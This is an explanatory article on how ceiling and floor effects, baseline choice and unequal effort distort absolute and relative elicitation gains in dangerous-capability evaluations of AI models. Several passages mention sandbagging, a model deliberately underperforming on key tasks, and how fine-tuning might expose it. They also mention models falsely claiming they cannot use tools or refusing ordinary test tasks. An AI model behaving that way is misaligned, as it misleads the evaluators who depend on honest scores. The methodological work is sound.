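# Ceiling effects and the choice between absolute and relative gains in measuring AI capability elicitation

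## What elicitation gains are and why the top of the scale distorts them

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model's best performance on a task, for example by putting solved examples in the prompt, connecting the model to software tools or training it further. Evaluators use it when they test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, and they often report the elicitation gain, which is how far the score rose as a result. Test scores have a top and a bottom, so the same improvement in a model can produce a large or a small gain, depending on where the model started and on whether the evaluator subtracts or divides the scores before and after elicitation. This makes gains hardest to compare between an older, weaker model and a newer, stronger one.

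### Dangerous-capability evaluations and default scores

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model has skills that could contribute to serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists among these skills cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and assesses the models against levels named High and Critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two chemical and biological thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

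Evaluators cannot safely observe such outcomes, so they use substitute tasks. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the process into four steps: specify a measure of risk, construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, elicit the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolate to the original risk. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a current example of a proxy, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then plan how to validate its findings.

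A default score, which comes from a plain prompt and no further effort, is a poor basis for the extrapolation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully), and notes that a model can fail to perform without lacking competence. Guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describe many failures as "spurious". For example, a model may refuse on ethical grounds, wrongly reply that it cannot use the internet, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused, or a bug in the test software may cut off the instructions. A little fine-tuning or debugging removes such failures, whereas faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept has no obvious fix. METR presents these categories as informed guesses from experience, which it had not tested experimentally.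 Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous skills. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, scores knowledge and refusal separately because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them.

The shortfall can be very large. In CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, some tests require a model to exploit a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. Meta's prompt gave the model the program's source code and allowed only an answer, with no reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, then gave the same model room to reason, a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. It scored 0.71 with one attempt per problem and 1.00 with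 ten.

Scores can also differ more between testing teams than between models. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, an increase one-tenth the size of the gap between the two teams.

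### The main elicitation techniques

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model what kind of answer the evaluator wants. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The evaluator can also prompt the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) report in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that chain of thought tends to help larger models more than smaller ones. Some current models have a reasoning mode that evaluators can switch on or off.

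Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser let a model act as well as write. A scaffold is the program around the model that passes it the task, carries out the actions it chooses, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. One simple scaffold, ReAct, alternates reasoning with action; more elaborate ones divide the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five recent models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points, though the simplest scaffold also came with a different set of tools, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference. More elaborate scaffolds do not always help. METR (2024) found that two open-source agents did noticeably worse than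 its own basic scaffold with the same model.

Evaluators can also give a model repeated attempts. They may count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, or pick one answer by majority vote or with a second model that rates the candidates. Counting any success has a strong effect on problems that a model solves only occasionally. If each attempt succeeds independently 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This method is fair when an attacker could also check the answers, for example by seeing whether a program crashes.

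Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller and more specific set of data, which changes the model's weights. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

Developers train a "helpful-only" version of a model to follow instructions but leave out the usual training to refuse, so that refusals aren't counted as inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results from such a version on a simulated covert influence campaign. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish scores both with and without safety measures, since a model may look safe only because it is still weak. Redwood Research points out that general training such as this could miss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a few strategically important tasks. It discusses fine-tuning the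 model on the dangerous task itself as a remedy.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to general-purpose AI models, commits its signatories to elicitation that at least matches both the state of the art and what the relevant misusers could achieve. Developers differ in how much they disclose about their elicitation techniques. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists several techniques each for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and records "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

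### Absolute gain, relative gain and human uplift

The baseline score is the model's score before the elicitation under study. The elicited score is the same model's score on the same test afterwards. Two measures of the gain follow directly:

absolute gain = elicited score − baseline score

relative gain = elicited score ÷ baseline score

Evaluators state absolute gain in percentage points and relative gain as a multiple. In METR's experiments, the raw version of GPT-4 scored about 5% on 195 moderately easy tasks for AI agents, and the version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023 scored about 30%. OpenAI's training therefore raised the score by about 25 points, or a factor of 6. METR then gave the later version better tools, a better scaffold and a model to choose among candidate actions, and it reached 38%. This was a gain of 8 points, or a factor of 1.27, and was not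 statistically significant. A reported gain is unclear unless the evaluator names the baseline, because the same score can be the result of one comparison and the baseline for another, as the 30% is here.

People also call elicitation gains "uplift", which invites confusion with human uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Researchers usually measure human uplift by comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns human uplift, because it refers to what a person with basic training could achieve. Either kind of uplift can occur without the other. Better prompting might double a model's score on written biology questions but do nothing for novices whose difficulty is handling laboratory equipment. A model that gains nothing from elicitation might still help those novices a great deal.

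### Ceiling and floor effects

The limits of the scale restrict both measures, and they do so unequally for weak and strong models:

Baseline 90%: at most 100 − 90 = 10 points, and at most 100 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.11 times the baseline.

Baseline 2%: at most 100 − 2 = 98 points, and at most 100 ÷ 2 = 50 times the baseline.

No elicitation technique can double a score of 90%, because the maximum is 100%. The largest possible relative gain falls from a factor of 10 at a baseline of 10% to a factor of 2 at a baseline of 50%. This limit falls as models improve and their baselines rise, whatever happens to the techniques, so we should expect relative gains to decline over several generations of models for this reason alone.

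A ceiling effect is the loss of information that occurs when scores lie at or near the highest value a test can give. In the Project Zero results, for example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests with both ten and twenty attempts per problem. On a harder group of tests, in which the model had to make a program crash, the same increase in attempts raised its score from 0.69 to 0.76. The extra attempts may have been just as useful for buffer overflows, but the scores could not go any higher. Glazunov and Brand described their overall improvement as "up to 20x", which is also the largest multiple possible from a baseline of 0.05. When they reran Meta's original prompt, the model scored 0.02. With that baseline, the relative gain would be 50x, while the absolute gain would rise only from 95 points to 98.

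The choice of measure can also change which model appears to gain more. Suppose that elicitation raises an older model's score from 2% to 12% and a newer model's from 90% to 97%. The older model gains more in percentage points (10 against 7) and as a multiple of its starting score (6 against 1.08). But the newer model's failure rate falls from 10% to 3%, so its normalised gain, the share of remaining errors removed, is 70%, compared with about 10% for the older model. Log-odds gain, the change in the logarithm of the odds of success, is larger for the older model.

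A floor effect is the same loss of information at the bottom of the scale. If a test gives credit only for finished tasks, a model that cannot begin a ten-step task and a model that completes nine steps and then fails both score zero. Elicitation that raised a model from the first level of performance to the second would show no gain. Relative gain is calculated by dividing by the baseline, so it is undefined when the baseline is zero and unstable when the baseline is just above zero. On a test of 100 tasks, for example, a model that goes from solving one task to solving two has doubled its score.

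On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the expected score from guessing. With four options per question that is 25%, so a model that knows nothing can gain at most 75 points, or a factor of 4. Guessing also shrinks measured gains above the floor. A model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 10 + 90 ÷ 4 = 32.5% on average. If elicitation doubles its knowledge to 20%, its average score rises to 20 + 80 ÷ 4 = 40%, which is a gain of only 7.5 points, or a factor of 1.23. Guessing can matter on open-ended tasks too, and METR's guidelines treat occasional success on very hard tasks as a possible sign of it.

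Test designers sometimes avoid the floor by leaving out tasks that no model can do, but this can bias the results. METR included some groups of tasks only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded on at least one of them, and warned that this may have inflated the differences it measured.

### Why evaluators compare gains across models

One reason is to set a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues argue that a model's score on the day of the test is a lower bound, because later techniques may raise it. They suggest that developers trigger protective measures before a model reaches the level the developers consider dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy did something similar by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. Evaluators decide how wide the margin should be by looking at how much elicitation raised earlier models' scores, but this can produce projected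 scores above the maximum of 100%. If they used METR's 8 points as the margin, a new model scoring 95% would have a projected score of 103%. If they used the factor of 1.27 instead, the projection would exceed 100% for every model scoring above about 79%.

Evaluators also want to forecast what outsiders could add to a model's capabilities after release, but how far testing can settle this is disputed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities as a fundamental limit of evaluation. Redwood Research is more hopeful about the narrower case in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. A developer's testers can then bound what attackers will achieve, provided the testers are at least as skilled and as numerous. No team can match the whole machine learning research community, however, so developers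 must either forecast later improvements or repeat their tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests protects people only while the developer can still restrict the model, which is no longer possible once someone has published or stolen the weights. After that, the developer can't make up for a mistaken forecast. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls such experiments a promising and cheap way to predict future capabilities, though it offers no record of successful predictions.

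The remaining reason is practical, since evaluators must decide how much effort to put into elicitation. METR's guidelines let them stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. If stronger models needed less help, evaluators could skip much of this work. To test that idea, Starace predicted in advance that the most capable models would show smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds, but the results did not support the prediction. After Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, was 3 points on GAIA's easier questions and 28 points on the harder ones. The small gap might mean that the model needs little help with easy questions, or that it already answered most of them correctly with any scaffold, which left little room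 for a difference.

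## Fixing the question and the baseline

Before choosing between absolute and relative gain, an evaluator should settle which decision the test will inform, because some decisions don't depend on a gain. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also advises outside evaluators to work out why they are running a test before they pick one. It says the purpose affects the choice of tasks, the scoring and the reporting.

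### The quantity each decision needs

A developer checking whether a model has reached a danger threshold needs the elicited score. If the threshold is 60%, a model that reaches 65% has crossed it, whether it started from 10% or from 58%. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose between absolute and relative gain, and a ceiling matters only if the threshold is close to the top of the scale.

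Testers have to try hard enough, and how hard that is depends on whom they are standing in for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The budget alone can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A 20% threshold would fall between those two results. For its May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested snapshots from several points in training, including helpful-only versions. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so the company gave its decision-makers the scores of all of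 them.

A safety margin covers improvements that nobody has made yet, so setting one requires a forecast of further gains. The forecast should start from the best score the testers have reached. Suppose a model scores 20% by default and 45% after the testers' work, and the developer expects outsiders eventually to get 30 points above the default. The projected score is 50%, 5 points above the testers' result. Adding the 30 points to the 45% would give 75%, because it would count the testers' 25-point gain twice.

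Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment for SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly such enhancements improve, using gains converted into training compute, but concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well different enhancements combine. If a better prompt and a better scaffold fix the same failures, a forecast that adds their separate gains will be too high.

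Evaluators searching for hidden capability need to measure the gain itself. Redwood Research describes fine-tuning a model on some dangerous tasks and then scoring it on others. A large jump after very little training suggests that the model already had the skill and wasn't displaying it. However, training can also teach a new skill, and a small gain doesn't rule out sandbagging. If evaluators have only ten dangerous tasks and train on five, the model might be sandbagging on one important task among the other five, and the training may not change its performance there. A baseline near 100% leaves little room for a gain, but a model that scores that high also has little capability left to hide on that test.

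The claim that elicitation matters less for newer models is the hardest to check, because it requires comparing gains across models. The evaluator has to define the baseline the same way for each model, put comparable effort into eliciting each one's capabilities, and choose a measure of gain that the scale's limits don't distort. An error in any of these can produce a trend unrelated to the models.

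### Candidate baselines and why they move

Developers now build into their models much of what evaluators once had to add. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, and an evaluator has to show it examples before it will behave like an agent. By June 2023, GPT-4 followed instructions and could call tools in a format OpenAI had built for this. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, had a built-in reasoning mode. Each change raised the score an evaluator gets with no special effort.

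Suppose an older model answers 40% of a test's questions correctly from a plain prompt and 60% when the evaluator asks it to reason step by step. A newer model reasons without being asked, and scores 75% from the plain prompt and 77% with the request. The gain from asking falls from 20 points to 2 because the developer has already made the newer model reason by default. But if the newer model scores only 50% with its reasoning mode off, reasoning raises its score by 25 points, compared with 20 for the older model.

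There are three common baselines, and a gain over each one answers a different question:

| Baseline | What a gain over it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Everything that later training, prompting and tools add | Few outsiders have access, and the model needs careful prompting to do anything useful |
| Released model with a plain prompt | What a user or evaluator adds to the product as shipped | The baseline rises as developers build in more, and the model cannot act on its own in agent tasks |
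| Released model with a standard scaffold | What custom work adds to ordinary practice | The standard scaffold may suit some models better than others |

A developer estimating how much its own training contributes to risk should use the pretrained model as the baseline. Someone deciding whether custom scaffolding is worthwhile should use the released model in a standard scaffold. An evaluator studying reasoning or tool use across several generations of models may have to turn that feature off in models that have it built in to get a comparable baseline, although a model that learned to rely on reasoning may do unusually badly without it.

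The evaluator should also score the baseline and the elicited model on the same items, and keep those items out of the tuning. If someone repeatedly revises a prompt against the test questions, the elicited score rises partly because the prompt fits those questions. The baseline doesn't rise, so the measured gain is too large by the full amount of that error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. On a test of 195 items, that would leave roughly 40 to 60 for the final result.

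### How the baseline changed GPT-4's gain

METR's GPT-4 experiments, published in March 2024, used models that are long out of date, but they compare several starting points for one model on the same tasks. The 195 tasks fell into 12 families. Some involved coding, repairing servers or simple hacking, and one was a small machine learning experiment. Three question-answering families supplied 137 tasks and 55% of the weight, which METR acknowledged was too much. METR developed its agents on other tasks, so it could use the whole set for the final measurement.

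METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The basic one had a short prompt and could run Bash and Python commands. The second used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools. The third added web browsing, file editing, vision and tools for structured reasoning. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model chose among them. To make the reward model, METR fine-tuned a copy of the same model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

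METR ran the pretrained GPT-4 and its first two public versions in the basic scaffold, then moved the June 2023 version through the other three. It also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in all four. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off. The main GPT-4 results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals:

| What changed | Baseline score | Elicited score | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
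|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's further training | 5 ± 2% | 30 ± 6% | 25 points | 6.0 |
| Better scaffold, tools and choice of actions | 30 ± 6% | 38 ± 6% | 8 points | 1.27 |
| Both | 5 ± 2% | 38 ± 6% | 33 points | 7.6 |

(METR's own summary gives the first gain as 26 points.)

The same elicited score of 38% therefore represents a gain of either 33 or 8 points, depending on the baseline. The larger figure is relevant to a developer that tests a model before teaching it to follow instructions. METR concluded that developers should at least do this training before they evaluate a model. It compared the effect of OpenAI's training to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. The 8-point gain is a better guide to what outsiders might add to a finished product, but it was not statistically significant, so the results are compatible with no improvement.

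They don't show that little was left to gain, either. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

The 5% baseline is also weak because METR spent only a day or two on the pretrained model's prompt. If another week of work had raised that score to 10%, the gain from OpenAI's training would have fallen from 25 points to 20, or from a factor of 6 to a factor of 3.

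METR's warning about inflated differences applies to the test as a whole, since it had looked for tasks of informative difficulty. Tasks that every agent fails, or that every agent solves, contribute nothing to a difference in average scores, so leaving them out makes the average difference larger. Suppose that METR had doubled its test by adding tasks of equal total weight that no agent could do. The scores of 5% and 38% would become 2.5% and 19%. The absolute gain would halve to 16.5 points, but the relative gain would still be 7.6. If every agent could do the added tasks, the scores would become 52.5% and 69%. The absolute gain would again be 16.5 points, but the relative gain would fall to 1.31. A gain in either unit is thus partly a description of the task list. (Where evaluators choose tasks by looking at noisy trial results, regression to the mean adds a further distortion.)

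### What later measurements found

More recent studies mostly start from a released model in a simple scaffold, so their gains can be compared with METR's 8-point step rather than the 25 points that came from OpenAI's training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest model on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, in a minimal scaffold with the strongest in the best scaffold built by outside developers. The difference was largest in late 2024, when AISI put it at "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". That could mean 40 percentage points or a factor of 1.4, which are very different unless the baseline is close to 100%.

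The two lines have since begun to converge, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was because scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark was saturated, or scaffold developers were lagging behind new models. It also acknowledged that its testing in general may underestimate what models can do, because it often lacks access to fine-tuning and doesn't always build scaffolds for particular tests.

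METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two commercial coding agents, which their makers had optimised for their own models, with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared each with one of its scaffolds. It measured the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Neither product clearly outperformed METR's scaffold. When METR resampled the results to estimate their uncertainty, Claude Code beat the scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. The commercial agents may have been at a disadvantage, since people usually use them interactively and METR's tasks had no human to consult.

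Larger token budgets, by contrast, have become more useful with newer models. In METR's 2024 study, success levelled off by 500,000 tokens. AISI and Irregular found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on cyber tasks, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

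AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the same pattern in time horizons, measured as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the current frontier's from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Testing only at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated both the newest models and the speed of progress.

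The technique makes a difference even within one study. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. They estimated the effect of splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten separate attempts, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, this raised the average score from 0.417 to 0.606. But the gain tended to be smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The trend is only suggestive because it rests on six models and, for FrontierMath, twelve problems.

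McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit revised answers. Newer models tended to benefit less from this on two of the benchmarks. The researchers link this decline to newer models getting more answers right the first time, which leaves less room to improve. A ceiling may therefore explain part of the decline, but it can't explain the growing benefit of larger token budgets, because a ceiling would limit the strongest models most.

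Whether newer models need less elicitation therefore depends on the technique. On these tests, extra attempts raise newer models' scores less than older models', long token budgets raise them more, and custom scaffolds show no clear advantage over simple ones. The result for token budgets also depends on the baseline, which here is the smaller budget. If that budget is small enough, every model scores zero, and the gain from extra compute equals the final score.

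### Equal effort for each model

In the same May 2025 system card, Anthropic reports that its new models, Claude Sonnet 4 (0.365) and Claude Opus 4 (0.355), scored lower than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 (0.440) on an internal set of AI research tasks. Anthropic was still investigating, but suggested that this might partly be because it had optimised the prompts and settings mainly for Sonnet 3.7.

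How much such a handicap matters depends on the decision. Anthropic used the tasks to rule out a dangerous level of research ability, with a cut-off of 0.6. Opus 4 scored 0.245 below the cut-off, nearly three times its gap to Sonnet 3.7. Matching the older model would not have changed Anthropic's conclusion, though the system card doesn't show how much Opus 4 could have improved with better prompts. The ranking of the models is much less certain than that conclusion.

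A comparison of gains would be even less reliable. If an evaluator measures each model first with a plain prompt and then with prompts fitted to the older one, the older model will show a large gain and the newer model a small one, which could be mistaken for evidence that newer models need less elicitation. Unequal effort can also have the opposite effect. In the 2024 study, METR did most of its development work on GPT-4 and applied the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have made the older model's gains look too small.

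One remedy is to give all models identical prompts, scaffolds and budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues did. They recommend that anyone tracking progress compare models at matched budgets over a wide range. Identical settings prevent evaluators from favouring one model with extra work, but they can still suit some models better than others. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better in the simple ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in the more elaborate Triframe, so using only one of these scaffolds would have put one of the models at a disadvantage.

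The alternative is to give each model the same allowance of tuning work, such as 20 prompt revisions and two days of an engineer's time, and to report its best result on the reserved items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science permits different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance, but requires the same scoring rules for all models. It also asks evaluators to record what they changed in each revision, why, and how the score changed. Readers can then see which models were still improving when the allowance ran out. For those models, the elicited score and the gain are both underestimates.

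## Checking a test for ceilings and repairing it

After settling the baseline, the evaluator should check whether the test has room to show a gain. It's better to do this before computing the gain, because an evaluator who has seen the result may be tempted to blame a ceiling if it is disappointing and overlook one if it is pleasing. Evaluators can often repair a test that lacks room, but every repair has a drawback, and most make the new scores incomparable with the old ones.

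### Four checks to run first

The evaluator should first count the questions that can't show a gain, because the model always solves them or no model ever does. Suppose a test of 100 questions has 60 that the model always solves and 15 that no model ever has, which leaves 25 that can show a change. If elicitation raises the score from 72% to 82%, it has fixed 10 of the 13 failures it could have fixed, but someone who saw only the scores would think it had fixed 10 of 28. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) drops every question on which all its models gave the same result before selecting a smaller test.

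Questions can also be less varied than they look. In April 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox 147 browser. The model had to turn a crash into an attack that copied a secret, with five trials per group, or 250 in all. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever group it started from. A technique that helped the model exploit those two bugs would have raised scores across the whole test.

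Errors in the answer key create a ceiling below 100%. If the key is wrong for 4 questions out of 100, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%. A rise from 90% to 93% then removes half of the model's real errors, rather than the three in ten calculated from a ceiling of 100%. To estimate the ceiling, an expert can re-mark the questions that the strongest models get wrong, plus a sample of those they get right, since some errors in the key give credit for wrong answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the questions that fail to separate strong models from weak ones have wrong labels. Grading software can also make errors. Anthropic discovered that its grader for Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, had marked some successful submissions as incorrect, and warned that its corrected scores might not match earlier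 ones.

A multiple-choice score also includes lucky guesses, which make the model look closer to the top than it is. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, then:

share of answers known = (score − guessing score) ÷ (100% − guessing score)

With four options per question, a score of 85% corresponds to knowing 80% of the answers and guessing at random on the rest. This correction for guessing is too small if the model can rule out some options. Test designers can also make guessing nearly useless. Anthropic uses a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If a question had five statements, a random selection would be right about once in 32 tries. For agent tasks, the evaluator can submit an empty or trivial answer and see what score it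 earns.

The remaining check is to compare the single-attempt score with the best of many attempts. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of SecureBio questions about creative ways to engineer harmless organisms. The model averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took its best answer from 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because an attacker couldn't verify which answers were correct.

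Taking the best of many attempts also narrows the differences between scores. Suppose elicitation raises the chance of solving a problem from 10% to 50% per attempt, a gain of 40 points. With 30 attempts, the same improvement raises the chance of at least one success from about 96% to nearly 100%, a gain of only about 4 points. Evaluators who need the best-of-many score, for example to represent an attacker who can check answers, should also report the single-attempt score.

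### How information disappears near the top

A score of 99% on 100 questions seems more precise than a score of 50%, because its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is 1 percentage point rather than 5. The standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions.

However, a point near the top is a larger share of the remaining errors, and the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), stretch the scale to reflect this. A small change in the score produces a change in the log-odds that is 1/(p(1−p)) times as large. Multiplying the standard error of the score by this factor gives:

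standard error of the log-odds = 1/√(n·p·(1−p))

| Score on 100 questions | Standard error in points | Standard error in log-odds | Questions needed for a log-odds error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.25 | 156 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2,525 |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent and about equally hard. At 99% it gives only a rough estimate, because the estimate depends on a single failure.

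A gain near the ceiling is much harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 84% on a 100-question test and another improves from 95% to 99%. Both gains are about 1.65 in log-odds. If the two scores in each pair vary independently, the first gain is nearly five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The second is only 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

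The same arithmetic applies to single questions in item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. In the version that Hofmann and colleagues use, the information from a question is a²·P·(1−P), where P is the model's chance of success and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply success depends on ability. Information peaks when P is 50%, which is when the question's difficulty matches the model's ability. If discrimination is equal, about 25 questions that the model solves 99% of the time provide as much information as one that it solves half the time.

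A perfect score has no finite log-odds, because the formula divides by a failure rate of zero, but it still puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. If a model failed 3% of questions of this kind, its chance of getting 100 right in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A score of 100 out of 100 therefore establishes, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%. For other perfect scores, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of questions. A perfect score sets no lower limit, so the true failure rate could be 2% or one in a million, and a technique that reduced it from one to the other would probably show no gain on the test.

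Repeated attempts tighten this limit only for the questions already in the test. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench puzzles, and the model succeeded every time. Those 350 successes put its failure rate on these puzzles below about 0.9%. For new puzzles of the same kind, the limit is about 8%, because the model was tested on only 35 different puzzles. Anthropic left out the other five Cybench puzzles because of infrastructure constraints. If the model had failed all five, its score would have been 87.5%.

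Rescaling the scores can't recover the information lost at a ceiling. On a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Their IRT model spread those 67 over nearly five units of its ability scale. The difference between a model at 0.957, with 43 unsafe responses, and one at 0.999, with one, is real. But two models with one and two unsafe responses could easily switch order in a rerun.

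### Two meanings of "saturated"

Developers call a test saturated when scores have reached its ceiling or when models have passed a lower threshold that someone set. These two conditions affect the measurement of gains differently.

In the May 2025 system card, Anthropic considered the VCT saturated because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the human expert average of only 22.1%. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.4%, so the test still distinguished between models, and the top score was still about 43 points below the maximum. The same system card describes a programming task as saturated after Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, or 33%. This was above the 20% threshold below which Anthropic could rule out a certain level of software engineering skill, but the model still failed two-thirds of the trials.

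Anthropic's use of "saturated" makes sense for its own decision, because once a model has passed the mark, the test can no longer show that the model lacks the skill, however much higher it scores. But someone measuring an elicitation gain has no reason to discard the test. A reader who thinks "saturated" means that scores have reached the top might wrongly blame a ceiling for a small gain on the VCT.

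Scores on Cybench, by contrast, reached the maximum. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 puzzles when Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each. Mythos Preview later succeeded on every attempt, so no prompt, tool or scaffold could raise its score, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

A model can also score close to the maximum without passing the mark. On one of Anthropic's research tasks, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, Mythos Preview passed 77% of the complex tests, short of the 90% mark. Even so, the task had only about half as much room left for improvement as the VCT.

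### Dangerous-capability tests by late 2026

The Mythos Preview system card has scores for two successive models on many of the same tests:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mark set by Anthropic | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology questions) | 0.483 | 0.574 | 0.221 | 43 points |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 19 points |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 6 points |
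| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 0.67 | 0.83 | none | 17 points |
| Internal AI research suite | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 35 points |
| Speeding up language model training | 34× | 52× | 4× | no maximum |

In biology, the shorter written and computer-based tests were closest to their ceilings, and Anthropic had already stopped reporting those that Claude Opus 4.5 saturated. The second long virology task was also close to its limit, but models still could not reliably design DNA fragments that both assembled correctly and passed DNA suppliers' screening. Tests involving experts had the most room for improvement. In one, biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked it for 18 errors that would each ruin the procedure. Groups using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and groups using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

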